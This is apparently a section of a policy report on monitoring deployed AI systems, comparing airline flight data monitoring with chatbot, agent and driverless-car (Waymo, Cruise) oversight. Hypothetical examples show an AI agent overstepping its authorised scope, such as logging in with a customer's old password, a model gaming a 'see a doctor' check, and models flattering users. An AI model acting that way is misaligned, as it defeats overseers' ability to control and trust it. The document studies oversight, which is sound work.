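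That leaves reports from outsiders, which matter more for an open model than for a hosted one because the developer has no logs. Casper and colleagues note that many open developers take part in schemes that reward people for finding flaws. However, some major ones do not consistently promise to refrain from legal action against good-faith testers, and even put legal or technical obstacles in their way. Deterring these volunteers makes little sense for a developer that has no other source of information about its model in use.

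Developers describe few of these measures in their published documents. Casper and colleagues examined the reports for ten of the most downloaded language model families, one from each of the ten leading organisations. Six developers mentioned curating data for safety, and only the gpt-oss report included tampering tests. None mentioned staged release, ways of tracing copies or training the model to resist tampering. The researchers caution that developers may have done more than they wrote down.

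### Getting information back to the developer

The most ambitious proposals rely on the companies that rent out computing power. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) cites Heim and colleagues, who propose that these companies keep records, verify compliance and enforce the rules. This could cover open-weight models too, if they run on rented servers.

Ansari rated twenty ways of monitoring, verifying or controlling AI at the point of use, and found that fifteen already had supporting commercial technology. That readiness assumes that the deployer cooperates and the user is at most moderately skilled. It also depends on a commercial provider, so it doesn't extend to models that people run on their own computers. Checking customers' identities would be harder for ordinary use than for training, because training involves a few large customers booking long computing jobs, while ordinary use consists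 of huge numbers of small, often automated requests.

Other proposals put duties on deployers. OpenAI's terms already make zero-retention customers responsible for their users, and for any moderation and reporting that the law requires of them. These terms establish who must deal with misuse, but they do not ensure that OpenAI learns when the model itself misbehaves. A duty to report such behavior would close that gap. Complying would cost a large bank little relative to its size, but it would be a noticeable expense for a software supplier with ten employees. Williams and colleagues, whom Ansari also cites, would try voluntary guidance and duties on the original developer before regulating the firms that build on its models.

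A usage summary is cheaper and more private. Each month, the invoice agent's maker could tell the developer, without sharing any conversations, which model it had used, how many tasks the agent had carried out, and how many confirmed events of each kind had occurred, for example 40,000 tasks, twelve demands for money already paid and one unauthorised login. The task count would let the developer calculate event rates. It could also combine the figures from all its deployers to see whether wrong demands rose after the February update. Contracts could require this today, provided the deployers agreed on what to count.

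Summaries lose detail that is often needed to explain an event, and they can still compromise privacy. Rao and colleagues describe a trade-off between privacy and granularity, and cite a warning that timestamps and details in an incident report can help outsiders identify a user even if the report contains no name. If the software supplier has only three customers, anyone who reads "one unauthorised login" can infer that one of those three was affected.

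People who suffer harm can also report it directly. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommends adverse event reporting, which collects reports of harm after release, on the ground that no safety policy can prevent every bad outcome. Incident reporting laws could make some of these reports compulsory. Their great advantage is that they do not depend on how the model was deployed. A customer who receives a false payment demand can complain whether the model behind it ran in a developer's data centre or on a builder's laptop. But she may not know that a model was involved, let alone which one, so someone would have to trace it.

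The first objection to sharing these records is privacy. Activity logs may contain personal data that a deployer cannot legally share without consent, and its contracts with business customers may forbid sharing the logs at all. Logs can also expose trade secrets, such as customers' code and the workings of the deployer's own product, to a developer that may sell a competing product. Sharing counts instead of logs avoids much of this, which is a good reason to start with counts.

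Cost is a smaller but real objection for large firms. Anthropic does not charge for Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, but customers who store their own logs pay their cloud provider to store and move the data. They also have to pay staff to read the flags.

Unmonitored models also have value. Open weights let researchers examine a model without its developer's permission. Casper and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open-weight model whose release allowed independent safety research on a system near the frontier. They also warn that keeping some models closed could concentrate a great deal of power. Some users have good reasons to want no records kept elsewhere, such as a doctor who summarises patients' notes on an offline computer. A regulator could see that use only by monitoring private machines. Restricting the release of weights might not help either. Gomes, whom Ansari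 also cites, argues that restrictions without parallel controls on hardware only move the risk elsewhere.

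## Defining what counts as abnormal

Even with complete and timely records, a monitoring team has to tell its software what to look for. An airline can usually do this with a few numerical limits, but for most of what a general-purpose AI system does, nobody has written a limit that software could test.

### How an airline writes an event

The FAA's 2004 guidance includes a starter list of about 60 events, including excessive speed on approach. To detect this event, the software needs the aircraft's weight, airspeed, flap position and height above the runway. Below 1,000 feet, it flags any airspeed more than x knots above the landing reference speed, which comes from the flight manual and rises with the aircraft's weight. The FAA lets the airline choose x.

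The airline bases the threshold x on its own procedures. Suppose its pilots must fly the final approach five knots above the reference speed, and abandon the landing if they are more than 15 knots above it below 1,000 feet. The team might set the lowest severity level at 10 knots above the reference speed, the next at 15 and the highest at 20. An approach at 12 knots above then adds one to the monthly count, while one at 22 knots above leads to a call from the gatekeeper. The FAA also suggests dividing the event into height bands, which makes sense because 10 extra knots matter more at 50 feet than at 900.

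The team then tests the rule on real flights. Suppose the first month produces 400 flags from 3,000 approaches, mostly at one windy airport where gusts push the reading up for a second at a time. The team adds a condition that the speed must stay above the limit for three seconds, and the next month has 90 flags, although nobody is flying any better. The FAA wants airlines to document every change to a definition because a trend that mixes old and new definitions can mislead. Its model plan also has the airline re-analyse any data from before the programme's official start.

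### An event for unsafe medical advice

A monitoring event for a chatbot, called "gives unsafe medical advice", would be meant to detect replies that could lead someone to harm. That purpose is easy to state, but the trigger is hard to define.

Doses are the most promising place to start because they are numerical. In Britain the usual adult dose of paracetamol is two 500 mg tablets up to four times a day, so the software could flag any reply that recommends more than 4,000 mg a day. Suppose a nurse asks how much paracetamol she can give an adult patient, and the chatbot correctly gives the standard dose. Then a ten-year-old with a headache asks how much she can take and gets the same answer. The software would flag neither reply, even though the child's limit is about half the adult one and she could damage her liver by following the advice for several days.

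Monitoring can use limits that depend on circumstances if it has a record of those circumstances. For example, landing reference speed depends on the aircraft's weight, which the aircraft records. A chat log may not include the user's age or weight, or whether she is asking for herself. A developer can ask users for their age or try to estimate it, but a ten-year-old may be using her mother's account.

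Most medical advice has no number to check against a limit. Suppose a man of 55 describes tightness in his chest when he climbs stairs, and the chatbot tells him he has probably pulled a muscle. Most doctors would call that unsafe. If it tells him to see a doctor this week, some would say he should go today, and the right answer may depend on details he didn't type. The team can't set severity levels in the usual way either, because bad advice about chest pain has no scale like bank angle, where 60 degrees is further from normal than 45.

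The team might fall back on a rule that software can test, such as whether the reply tells the user to see a doctor. That rule would flag the correct answer to the nurse and miss a dangerous dose that came with "check with your doctor". If the developer then trained the model to pass this test, it would probably learn to add the phrase to every reply.

Defining abnormal behavior is a common difficulty in monitoring deployed AI systems. For a NIST study, Rao and colleagues held three workshops in April and May 2025 with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. They also reviewed 87 papers, and sorted the workshop comments and excerpts from the papers by theme. One participant said, "It's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how." Others asked whether anyone had established performance baselines, and wanted thresholds for deviations that would trigger a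 review. Participants also lacked good sets of correct answers to compare a system's output with. One said it matters whether the users are children, doctors or people in elder care, because this "changes the stakes".

Rao and colleagues set out to collect problems, and they worked from notes, not recordings. Their study is good evidence of what practitioners found hard in 2025, but it can't show how often undefined events cause a monitoring programme to fail.

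### Written rules for a model's behaviour

Airlines build their event sets from documents they already have. AI developers also have documents that describe how a model should behave. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, described in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) as its formal framework for model behaviour, and Anthropic rewrote the constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. A departure from these documents looks like a natural candidate for an event.

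The rules in OpenAI's Model Spec help a reviewer who already has a conversation in front of her. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list four revisions of the Model Spec between September 2025 and August 2026. The December 2025 version added principles for users aged 13 to 17, under which the model should, for example, refuse role-play involving self-harm. A reviewer who knows that the user is 15 can apply that rule without deciding for herself what is suitable for teenagers. The Model Spec also ranks its instructions, and no user or business can override the top level, called Root. Breaches of Root rules would make good events because no customer's settings could excuse them.

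Anthropic's document is harder to turn into events. It is 84 pages long and written mainly for Claude itself (Mor, Abend and colleagues, *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*). Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, reports that the company moved from rigid rules to reasoning from principles, but kept a few hard constraints, such as a ban on helping with biological weapons. *Anthropic releases new AI ‘constitution’ for Claude* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) reports that one reason for the rewrite was that Claude had struggled to apply the earlier instructions to new situations. That is a good reason to give a model principles, but principles flexible enough for unforeseen situations are difficult to turn into tests that software can run. A monitoring team also has to check that the document applies to its model, because Anthropic wrote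 it for its general-access models, and *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) warns that some specialised models do not fully fit it.

*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) tested how well a written specification settles hard cases. The researchers took 3,307 values that Claude models had shown in real conversations, such as "diplomatic cooperation", and paired them at random. AI models then wrote requests in which the two values conflict. In one, a user who presents in 30 minutes wants a paragraph telling her board, with no caveats, that moving to the cloud will definitely cut IT costs by 50%. Twelve models from four companies answered the requests. Of more than 300,000 requests, over 70,000 produced substantially different behaviour across most of the models.

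They then checked the answers of five OpenAI models against OpenAI's Model Spec, the only detailed specification available to the public. (Several of the researchers work at Anthropic, a competitor.) In a random sample of 1,000 of the requests, all five models fell short of the spec on 1.1%. In a sample of requests on which the five had disagreed strongly with each other, the figure was 5.1%. Zhang and colleagues attribute many of these shared failures to the spec itself. If five models give very different answers and none complies, two of the spec's principles may conflict, so that no answer could comply. In other cases, very different answers all complied, so the spec gave no guidance on which was better.

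The models might instead share a weakness from their training, and the study's percentages are a poor guide to ordinary use because the researchers designed the requests to create conflict. The most important finding for event definitions is how often the judges disagreed. Three AI models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, each read the whole spec and decided whether each answer complied. Any two of them agreed about 70% of the time, but judges giving random verdicts in the same proportions would have agreed nearly half the time. The three scored 0.42 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

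The event rate depended heavily on how the researchers counted the judges' objections. On the most divisive requests, all five models failed in 9.7% of cases if a majority of judges had to object, and in 49.4% if one objection was enough, with the same answers and the same spec. A team that uses a specification to define its events needs to set the voting rule as part of the definition, because changing the rule could multiply the event rate by five without any change in the model.

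Usage policies, the developer's rules about what customers may do with a model, are another possible source. They often forbid specific things, such as generating child sexual abuse material, which makes them useful for defining misuse. However, one participant told Rao and colleagues that many organisations do not monitor for such material when others have fine-tuned a model to produce it. Usage policies also mostly restrict users, and many failures involve a user who did nothing wrong. When the building firm's agent asks a customer for £4,200 he has already paid, no one has broken the usage policy.

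### Baselines that every update resets

A team can detect changes in a model's replies without first defining a bad reply, using the equivalent of an airline's routine measurements. For a chatbot, the team could track the average length of replies, the share of requests the model refuses, and the share of medical conversations in which it recommends a doctor. For an agent, the team could track the number of tool calls per task.

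Comparing a new version of a model with the previous one can reveal problems quickly. In June 2025 OpenAI released an updated version of its o4-mini model that was meant to improve the length of its responses. Less than a week later it withdrew the update because its automated monitoring had detected an increase in content flags. OpenAI could compare the rate of flags with the rate before the release, without deciding in advance which replies would be unacceptable from this particular version.

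Engineers have long monitored simpler machine learning systems in this way. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 papers and other publications, explains that the correct answers are often unavailable while a system is in use. Engineers therefore use drift, a change in the inputs or in the system's predictions, as a proxy for a loss of accuracy.

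A baseline needs a period in which the system stays the same, and developers of hosted models seldom allow one. Between 10 January and 18 March 2026, OpenAI made three changes to how long GPT-5.2 thinks before answering in ChatGPT, and rewrote the instructions that set its default personality. It also updated GPT-5.2 Instant, introduced GPT-5.3 Instant and adjusted it 13 days later, and introduced two versions of GPT-5.4. It retired the GPT-5.1 models, so people who returned to an old conversation continued it with a different model. A January update also shortened the Extended thinking setting by mistake, and OpenAI restored it on 4 February.

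A baseline can also become out of date when the mix of users changes. Suppose half the people who ask a chatbot medical questions are nurses and half are members of the public. The chatbot recommends seeing a doctor in 10% of conversations with nurses and 40% of those with the public, or 25% overall. If the nurses' share then falls to 20%, the overall figure rises to 34%, although the model treats each group exactly as before. A change in users can also hide a change in the model, which is more dangerous. If the model became less careful with the public at the same time, and its rate for them fell from 40% to 29%, the overall figure would stay at about 25% and the team would not notice.

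Separate baselines for each group would solve this, if the team knew which users belonged to which group. For model updates, the developer can do better by leaving a random 5% of users on the old model for two weeks and comparing them with the rest. The two sets then have the same mix of users, apart from chance, so a lasting difference between them comes from the update.

Even a stable baseline shows only what is usual. If a model has flattered its users since its release, flattery is part of the baseline.

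### Narrowing the task

Makers of driverless cars specify the roads, speeds and weather in which a vehicle may drive itself, and a deployer can restrict a language model in a similar way. A pharmacy chain could offer a chatbot that answers questions only about the medicines the chain sells and asks for the patient's age and weight before giving a dose. The pharmacy would keep a table of the doses in the official leaflets. The event that failed earlier would then trigger exactly when the dose in the reply exceeds the dose in the table for a patient of that age and weight. The check would still fail if the user gave a wrong age, but the chatbot would at least have asked the ten-year-old for their age.

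*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) uses an even narrower example, a tool that estimates the probability of bleeding in each head scan. The possible errors, such as a missed bleed or an unnecessary treatment, are few enough to list. A senior radiologist can audit the results, and what happens to the patient later often shows which reading was right.

Restricting a general-purpose model to one subject removes most of what makes it useful. Customers will also ask a pharmacy's chatbot about chest pain whatever the notice on the screen says, so the team needs to define another event for answers to questions outside the permitted subject. Somebody still has to judge that from the text, but deciding whether a question concerns a medicine on the shelves is much easier than deciding whether advice is safe.

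Narrowing also means that each deployer needs its own event set. Some participants in the NIST workshops complained that metrics specific to one use make it hard to build common monitoring tools. Airlines have a milder version of this problem because they must fit events to each aircraft type and to their own procedures. The FAA notes that borrowing another carrier's list is much cheaper than starting from nothing, and pharmacies could also borrow from each other.

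### What an agent is authorised to do

Event definitions for AI systems come closest to aviation's when the system takes actions instead of only talking. In September 2025, OpenAI added a principle to its Model Spec that an agent should act only within a scope agreed with the user, covering permitted actions, subgoals and costs. If the deployer writes that scope down as a list of permitted systems, data and spending limits, software can check each of the agent's actions against it.

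The building firm could write the following event set for its invoice agent in an afternoon. The numbers are invented, and the firm would adjust them after the first few weeks.

| Event | Trigger | Lower severity | Higher severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown recipient | Email to an address that is not on the overdue list | The harness blocks it | The email goes out |
| Outside system | Connection to anything except the accounts database and the email service | The harness blocks it | The connection succeeds |
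| Changed accounts | Any command that would alter the database | The harness blocks it | The change goes through |
| Volume | More than 30 emails in a day | 31 to 60 | Over 60 |
| Spending | Model and tool costs above £2 for one task | £2 to £10 | Over £10 |

None of these rules requires anyone to interpret the agent's words. They resemble the FAA's event for flying too fast with the flaps out, in which the software looks up the maximum speed for each flap setting in a table. Blocked attempts are also useful to count. If the agent tries to reach an outside system three times per 10,000 tasks in April and 30 times per 10,000 in June, the firm has a warning before any attempt succeeds.

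The list has to name the systems the agent may use rather than rely on what its passwords will open. A login with a customer's password from an old email would then count as an event, even though the customer's system accepted it. If the agent can write and run its own code, the firm would also have to restrict the network that code runs on, since the code might open a connection without a separate tool call.

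Authorisation is sometimes vague. OpenAI's principle allows implicit as well as explicit agreement, and people give agents instructions like "sort out Mrs Patel's account". A reviewer may have to decide whether that instruction covered a refund. The firm can avoid most such cases by requiring approval for anything that isn't on the list, but if the agent asks too often, employees will start to approve requests without reading them.

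A more serious limitation is that an agent can do harm while staying within its scope. The email demanding £4,200 from a customer who has paid goes to an address on the overdue list, costs a few pence and breaks no rule in the table. An agent might also combine permitted steps into something nobody would have permitted, such as copying one customer's payment history into an email to another. The firm could write a rule against that combination, but only after somebody had thought of it.

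### Judgement in aviation's limits

Aviation's definitions of abnormal may be less tidy than this comparison suggests. The FAA left most of the thresholds in its starter list blank, and some of those it did supply are based on custom, such as the "generally accepted" limit of 1.5 g for turbulence. Using the flaps and speedbrakes together counts as an event only if the airline's manual prohibits it, so the same manoeuvre can be abnormal at one airline and ordinary at another. For heavy braking, the FAA suggests adding up the brake pressure readings after touchdown and using routine measurements to learn what is normal at each airport.

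Airlines can also look for problems that nobody has defined. Routine measurements help, and anomaly detection goes further. As Naveed and colleagues explain, an algorithm learns the patterns in normal data and picks out whatever does not fit. In flight data, it could find an approach whose speed, height and engine power were each within limits but rarely occurred together. An analyst would then decide whether the combination was dangerous.

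The objection is right about where aviation's limits come from, so the contrast between aircraft and AI is not simply one of objective versus subjective limits. But an airline decides only once that the limit should be 15 knots, and the software then applies it to every approach in the same way. Medical advice needs a new judgement for each reply, and the study by Zhang and colleagues shows how far those judgements can differ even when three AI judges have the same rules. Many of aviation's limits also depend partly on physical facts. An airline can decide how much margin to leave before the tail touches the runway on take-off, but the angle at which it touches depends on the aircraft.

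Anomaly detection carries over from aviation to some AI systems better than to others. Pilots approaching a runway all try to fly much the same path, so an unusual approach is more likely than most to be bad. Chatbot users have no common aim, so even the strangest conversation of the day may be harmless, and bad advice that the model gives to everyone will not look unusual. The invoice agent is more like the pilots because it does much the same job every day. If it normally makes three database queries per task and then makes 400 for one task, somebody should look at the log, even if every query was within its scope.

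A deployer can define abnormal events for an agent's actions nearly as exactly as an airline does for its flights, if it is willing to write down what the agent may do. For conversations outside a narrow task, it needs people or another model to judge the replies against written criteria, so the number of events it reports will be an estimate that depends on the judges.

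## Driverless cars: the closest working case

A driverless taxi is also an AI agent. It acts for hours without anyone approving each step, and engineers trained much of its software on examples instead of writing every rule. But its maker limits where and when it may drive, and its instruments measure what it does. If flight data monitoring suits any AI system, it should suit this one.

The best-documented fleet belongs to Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company, Alphabet. By December 2025 Waymo offered hundreds of thousands of driverless rides a week in five American cities, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025).

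### Why the method carries over

A driverless car's operational design domain is the set of conditions its maker specifies for it, which includes roads and weather and can also limit the area and time of day, according to *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), a letter to Waymo from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. A monitoring team can use software to check the car against these written limits, much as an airline can check its flights against a flight manual. If a car meant for clear weather drives into fog, software can flag it without anyone judging how well it drove. General-purpose chatbots come with no such limits.

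The car's behaviour is also measurable, because its sensors track its speed and its distance from nearby objects many times a second. Suppose a car is 12 metres behind a cyclist and closing at 6 metres a second. Unless one of them changes speed or direction, they will collide in two seconds. An operator could count each occasion when the time to collision falls below 1.5 seconds, whether or not a collision follows, and track the count as an airline tracks fast approaches.

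As in aviation, one company usually runs the whole fleet and reads its data. Waymo owned all 3,067 cars in a recall it filed in December 2025, so it knew which software each one had and could update them all itself (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, 2025). An airline has to retrain its pilots a few at a time, but Waymo has, in effect, the same driver in every car. One update can therefore correct the whole fleet within days, though a bad update can give every car the same fault.

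The worst failures are hard to miss, because a collision leaves damage, witnesses and often a police report.

### What operators record and what regulators receive

NHTSA had to ask the operator for its data, and the agency's letter shows how much an operator holds. For each incident of a certain kind, NHTSA requested the location, the exact software version and video from at least 30 seconds before to 30 seconds after. It also requested footage of any remote assistance, in which a person in an office advises the car. Finally, it asked for a synchronised picture of the car's planned path, the paths it had predicted for other road users, and everyone's speed.

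Operators do not routinely send records like these to the US regulator, which relies mainly on crash reports. Since 2021 it has required named companies to file these reports under a Standing General Order. The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025. It covers crashes on public roads in which the system was on at any time from 30 seconds before the impact. It applies to both driverless systems and Level 2 driver assistance, which steers and brakes while a human has to keep paying attention.

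| What happened | Driverless system | Level 2 assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Death, someone taken to hospital, an airbag deployed, or a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist struck | Report within 5 days | Report within 5 days |
| A vehicle towed away, with none of the above | Report within 5 days | No report |
| Other crash with expected damage above $1,000 | Report by the 15th of the next month | No report |
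| Less damage, but the car hit something or was the only vehicle involved | Report by the 15th of the next month | No report |
| Near miss or traffic violation without a crash | No report | No report |

The reporting period begins when the company hears of a crash from any source, including a news story or a lawsuit, even if it has not verified the account. A company that fails to report properly risks a civil penalty of up to $27,874 a day for each violation, up to a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

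NHTSA publishes the reports, but companies may ask it to keep three answers confidential: the version of the automation software, whether the car was inside its operational design domain, and the written narrative. Outside researchers need those answers to work out whether a new release made the cars worse.

The 2025 version of the order eased the rules. Companies previously had one day to report the most serious crashes and had to file an update on the tenth day, according to Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*, a law firm's note. NHTSA reviewed the order again in 2026 and kept it unchanged, while planning to turn it into a permanent regulation. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) explains that the agency declined to require reports of near misses because they would add to companies' paperwork. The same notice describes the order as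 an early-warning mechanism, but a report is triggered only by a crash, which is late by airline standards.

For the crashes it covers, the order can work well. On 23 January 2026 a Waymo car struck a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. Waymo told the regulator the same day and filed the required report on the fifth day, according to NHTSA (2026). *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) quotes Waymo's statement that the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact, and that its peer-reviewed model estimated an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. The claim may well be right, but Waymo supplied both the data and the model. It also doesn't address whether a careful driver would have been going 17 mph past double-parked cars at drop-off time.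 NHTSA opened an investigation that covers the car's intended behaviour near schools.

### Crash rates compared with human drivers

Waymo told CBS News in December 2025 that its cars had one fifth as many injury crashes as human drivers, and one twelfth as many crashes that injured pedestrians. The most detailed published comparison also comes from Waymo's researchers. It appeared in the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025 and covered 56.7 million driverless miles through January 2025.

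The researchers took Waymo's crashes from the reports filed under NHTSA's order and its mileage from the company. For each of 11 crash types, they compared Waymo's rate with that of human drivers in similar vehicles, on similar roads in the same areas. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%) and 91% fewer intersection crashes that set off an airbag (76% to 98%). None of the 11 types was significantly more common for Waymo.

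These are large effects, and anyone can check the crash count against the public reports. The mileage is harder to verify because the order requires companies to report crashes but not the miles their fleets have driven. The human figures are also uncertain because people often don't report minor crashes to the police. Waymo has to report nearly all of its own, so a fair comparison requires an estimate of the missing human crashes. The airbag result depends less on that estimate because few crashes that set off an airbag go unrecorded.

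The study covers too few miles to show whether Waymo's cars kill fewer people than human drivers do. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, explained the problem in 2016, when human drivers in the United States were causing about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If a driverless fleet had the same rate *r*, the chance of its covering *n* miles without a death would be e^(−*rn*). That chance falls to 5% when *rn* is about 3, or *n* is about 275 million miles. A fleet would have to drive that far without a death to show with 95% confidence that it was no deadlier than people. At the human rate, about 0.6 deaths would be expected over the 56.7 million miles in Waymo's study.

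Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, has long argued that a good average crash rate is not enough if the cars also do things no careful driver would do, or move risk from passengers to pedestrians. The rate combines all kinds of driving in one number, so it could improve even if the cars start doing something dangerous that they didn't do before.

### What Cruise left out

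On the evening of 2 October 2023, a car driven by a person hit a woman who was crossing a road in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The driverless car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car pulled over as programmed, dragging her about 20 feet.

Cruise had video of all this, and staff knew about the dragging before they met officials the next day. The company's first written reports to NHTSA left out the dragging. According to a review by lawyers Cruise hired, employees tried to show officials the full video, but a poor internet connection interrupted it in some of the meetings, and nobody pointed out the dragging. California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which licenses driverless cars in the state, suspended Cruise's permits on 24 October. Cruise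 recalled 950 cars to change how they respond after a collision. In 2024 it agreed to pay $1.5 million to NHTSA and $500,000 in a criminal case over a false report. General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi business that December.

The recording and the reporting deadline both worked, but the weak point was that a person at the company chose which parts of the record to describe. When NHTSA now asks for crash video, as in its letter to Waymo, it specifies footage up to the car's final point of rest, including anything relevant to safety after the impact, which would have covered the dragging. But the first report under the standing order still relies on a written account, and NHTSA has to ask for the footage. In August 2025 it opened an audit of compliance with the order, listed as NHTSA's *Compliance with Standing General Order 2021-01 Reporting Requirements* (2025).

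California's rules at the time required a report within ten days of any collision that caused damage or injury. Companies testing cars with a human at the wheel also had to submit annual counts of disengagements, when the human took over or the system gave up control. Many people used these counts to rank companies, but companies differed in which takeovers they counted, and those that tested on difficult streets looked worse than those that tested on quiet roads. An airline would make the same mistake if it compared raw event counts across airports.

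### The school buses

Every US state requires drivers to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. Waymo's cars could do this, but they were also designed to move out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. On 20 August 2025 Waymo released software that used a new method to predict what other road users would do. After that, according to Waymo's recall report, a car that had stopped for a bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus and drove on.

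On 22 September, Waymo's routine monitoring detected a car that had slowed to 5 mph and driven past a school bus's extended stop arm. In October, engineers investigating a rising rate of such events found the cause. On 30 October a safety committee decided to send out a fix without waiting for the next scheduled release, and by 17 November every affected car had it, eight weeks after the first known event. Up to this point, Waymo was doing what an airline does, and it corrected the problem before anyone got hurt.

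The regulator, however, learned about the problem from the news, because the standing order required no report when there had been no crash. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), which opened its investigation on 17 October, lists one incident, from a media report about a bus in Atlanta, and none from the manufacturer. NHTSA judged that there had probably been others, since Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

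Schools did most of the public counting. In 2024 the school district in Austin, Texas, fitted cameras to all 519 of its buses, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* (2026) describes how the system works. The cameras automatically send suspected violations to a contractor, BusPatrol, whose staff discard those that do not look like real offences. School police review the rest and send citations to the vehicles' owners for those they confirm. The system is close to flight data monitoring for other people's driving, since state law defines the event and people validate each detection.

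The district's cameras kept recording violations by Waymo cars after the fix. By 1 December the district had recorded its 20th violation of the school year. That month it lent Waymo a car park and seven buses for a four-hour test, but further violations on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January brought the total to 24. Children were visible in seven of the 22 videos that the local station KXAN had counted, according to The Independent's *Waymo cars breaking law in Austin despite software update, new video shows* (2026). Blad reported that Atlanta's schools had counted nine violations since May 2025. Any of those that happened before the August release that Waymo blamed must have had another cause.

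The incident of 12 January certainly involved a different problem, a wrong answer from remote assistance. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary findings, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the Waymo car stopped for the bus and sent remote assistance the question, "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Changing how the software weighs blocking a bus would not have prevented that. Five human drivers also passed the bus.

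Waymo defends its cars partly by comparing them with human drivers. Its chief safety officer told CBS News (*NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*) that there had been no collisions in these events and that he was confident the cars did better around school buses than people do. Waymo received only 24 of the more than 7,000 citations issued in Austin. An assistant chief of the school police replied that about 98% of those cited in the first semester did not get a second citation.

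Neither figure is strong evidence. A private motorist may meet a stopped school bus a few times a month, while Waymo says its fleet meets thousands a week, so a second citation is far more likely for Waymo even if it drives better. A fair comparison needs the number of violations per encounter for both Waymo and human drivers. NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus, but nobody seems to have the equivalent for human drivers. The lack of collisions doesn't prove much either. If one illegal pass in 20 ended with a car hitting a child, there would still be about a 29% chance of 24 passes without a collision.

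On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, a review of whether a recall's remedy worked. The agency said most of the incidents it had identified came after 17 November 2025, when Waymo reported the fix complete. The query covers 2,895 cars and is not a finding that the fix failed. The majority is hard to interpret without dates and mileage, because the period after the fix was much longer and the fleet may have driven more. The filing marks the total number of incidents as confidential, according to *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) from Bot Mutiny, a small news site that read the filing. Waymo said it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

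In November 2025 the Austin district had asked Waymo to take a blunter step and keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until the software was reliable. This would have narrowed the operational design domain by time of day. Waymo refused, according to the district.

### Rules for the time between crashes

In June 2026 the United Nations body that harmonises vehicle rules adopted two sets of regulations for automated driving. Manufacturers will need an audited safety management system and a documented case that the car poses no unreasonable risk. They must also monitor performance continuously after deployment and report on it, according to UN News (2026). The Japanese official who co-chaired the drafting group said the rules rely more on these measures than on pass-or-fail tests, as GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulation, reports. The rules are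 closer to flight data monitoring than the American order is, because they require manufacturers to study ordinary driving as well as crashes.

In May 2026 the drafters still had important details to work out, including thresholds and the practical implementation of in-service monitoring, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Until regulators agree on what counts as a reportable event, one manufacturer might report every illegal pass of a school bus and another only those where a child was in the road. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the motoring federation FIA welcomed the regulations but described them as the start of an evolving framework.

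The Council of the EU prepared the Union's position on the new regulation before the June vote. The EU's own approval rules for fully automated vehicles, adopted in 2022, already require manufacturers to report on how approved vehicles perform in service.

American policy is less settled. In June 2026 NHTSA withdrew a proposed voluntary programme for evaluating automated vehicles, according to Mondaq's *NHTSA Proposes Updates To Federal Brake Standards For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). In July it announced a three-year, $5 million consortium to gather data for the first national performance standard, according to Hunton's *NHTSA Takes Major Steps in Establishing an Autonomous Vehicle Framework* (2026). A planned rule would identify metrics to predict and track safety outcomes, according to a summary from the White House budget office (OMB).

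NHTSA has also found another pattern that crash reports would largely miss. On 8 July it wrote to driverless car developers about vehicles that had blocked ambulances and driven into emergency scenes, according to Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026). If a stationary taxi delays an ambulance by two minutes, a patient may die without any vehicle being damaged.

### What airlines and driverless fleets each have

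American driverless fleets have no common list of events short of a crash like the FAA's starter list, so each company decides for itself what counts as hard braking or a near miss. They also don't pool near misses the way airlines pool flight data. Some knowledge spreads through recalls. Waymo's public report on the school buses explains the fault clearly enough for a competitor's engineers to check their own software for it. But it came out after the fix, and only because Waymo's safety board had decided on a recall.

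Driverless car companies also lack the protection from enforcement that airlines with approved programmes have. They report to an agency that can fine them and demand a recall, and confidentiality under the order covers trade secrets. Fear of the consequences may be part of why Cruise said so little, but a regulator that had promised leniency would have had less power to make the next company disclose more. Airlines' protection covers what they find in routine data and has never allowed them to mislead investigators after an accident, so a similar promise for near misses need not weaken the penalties for hiding a crash.

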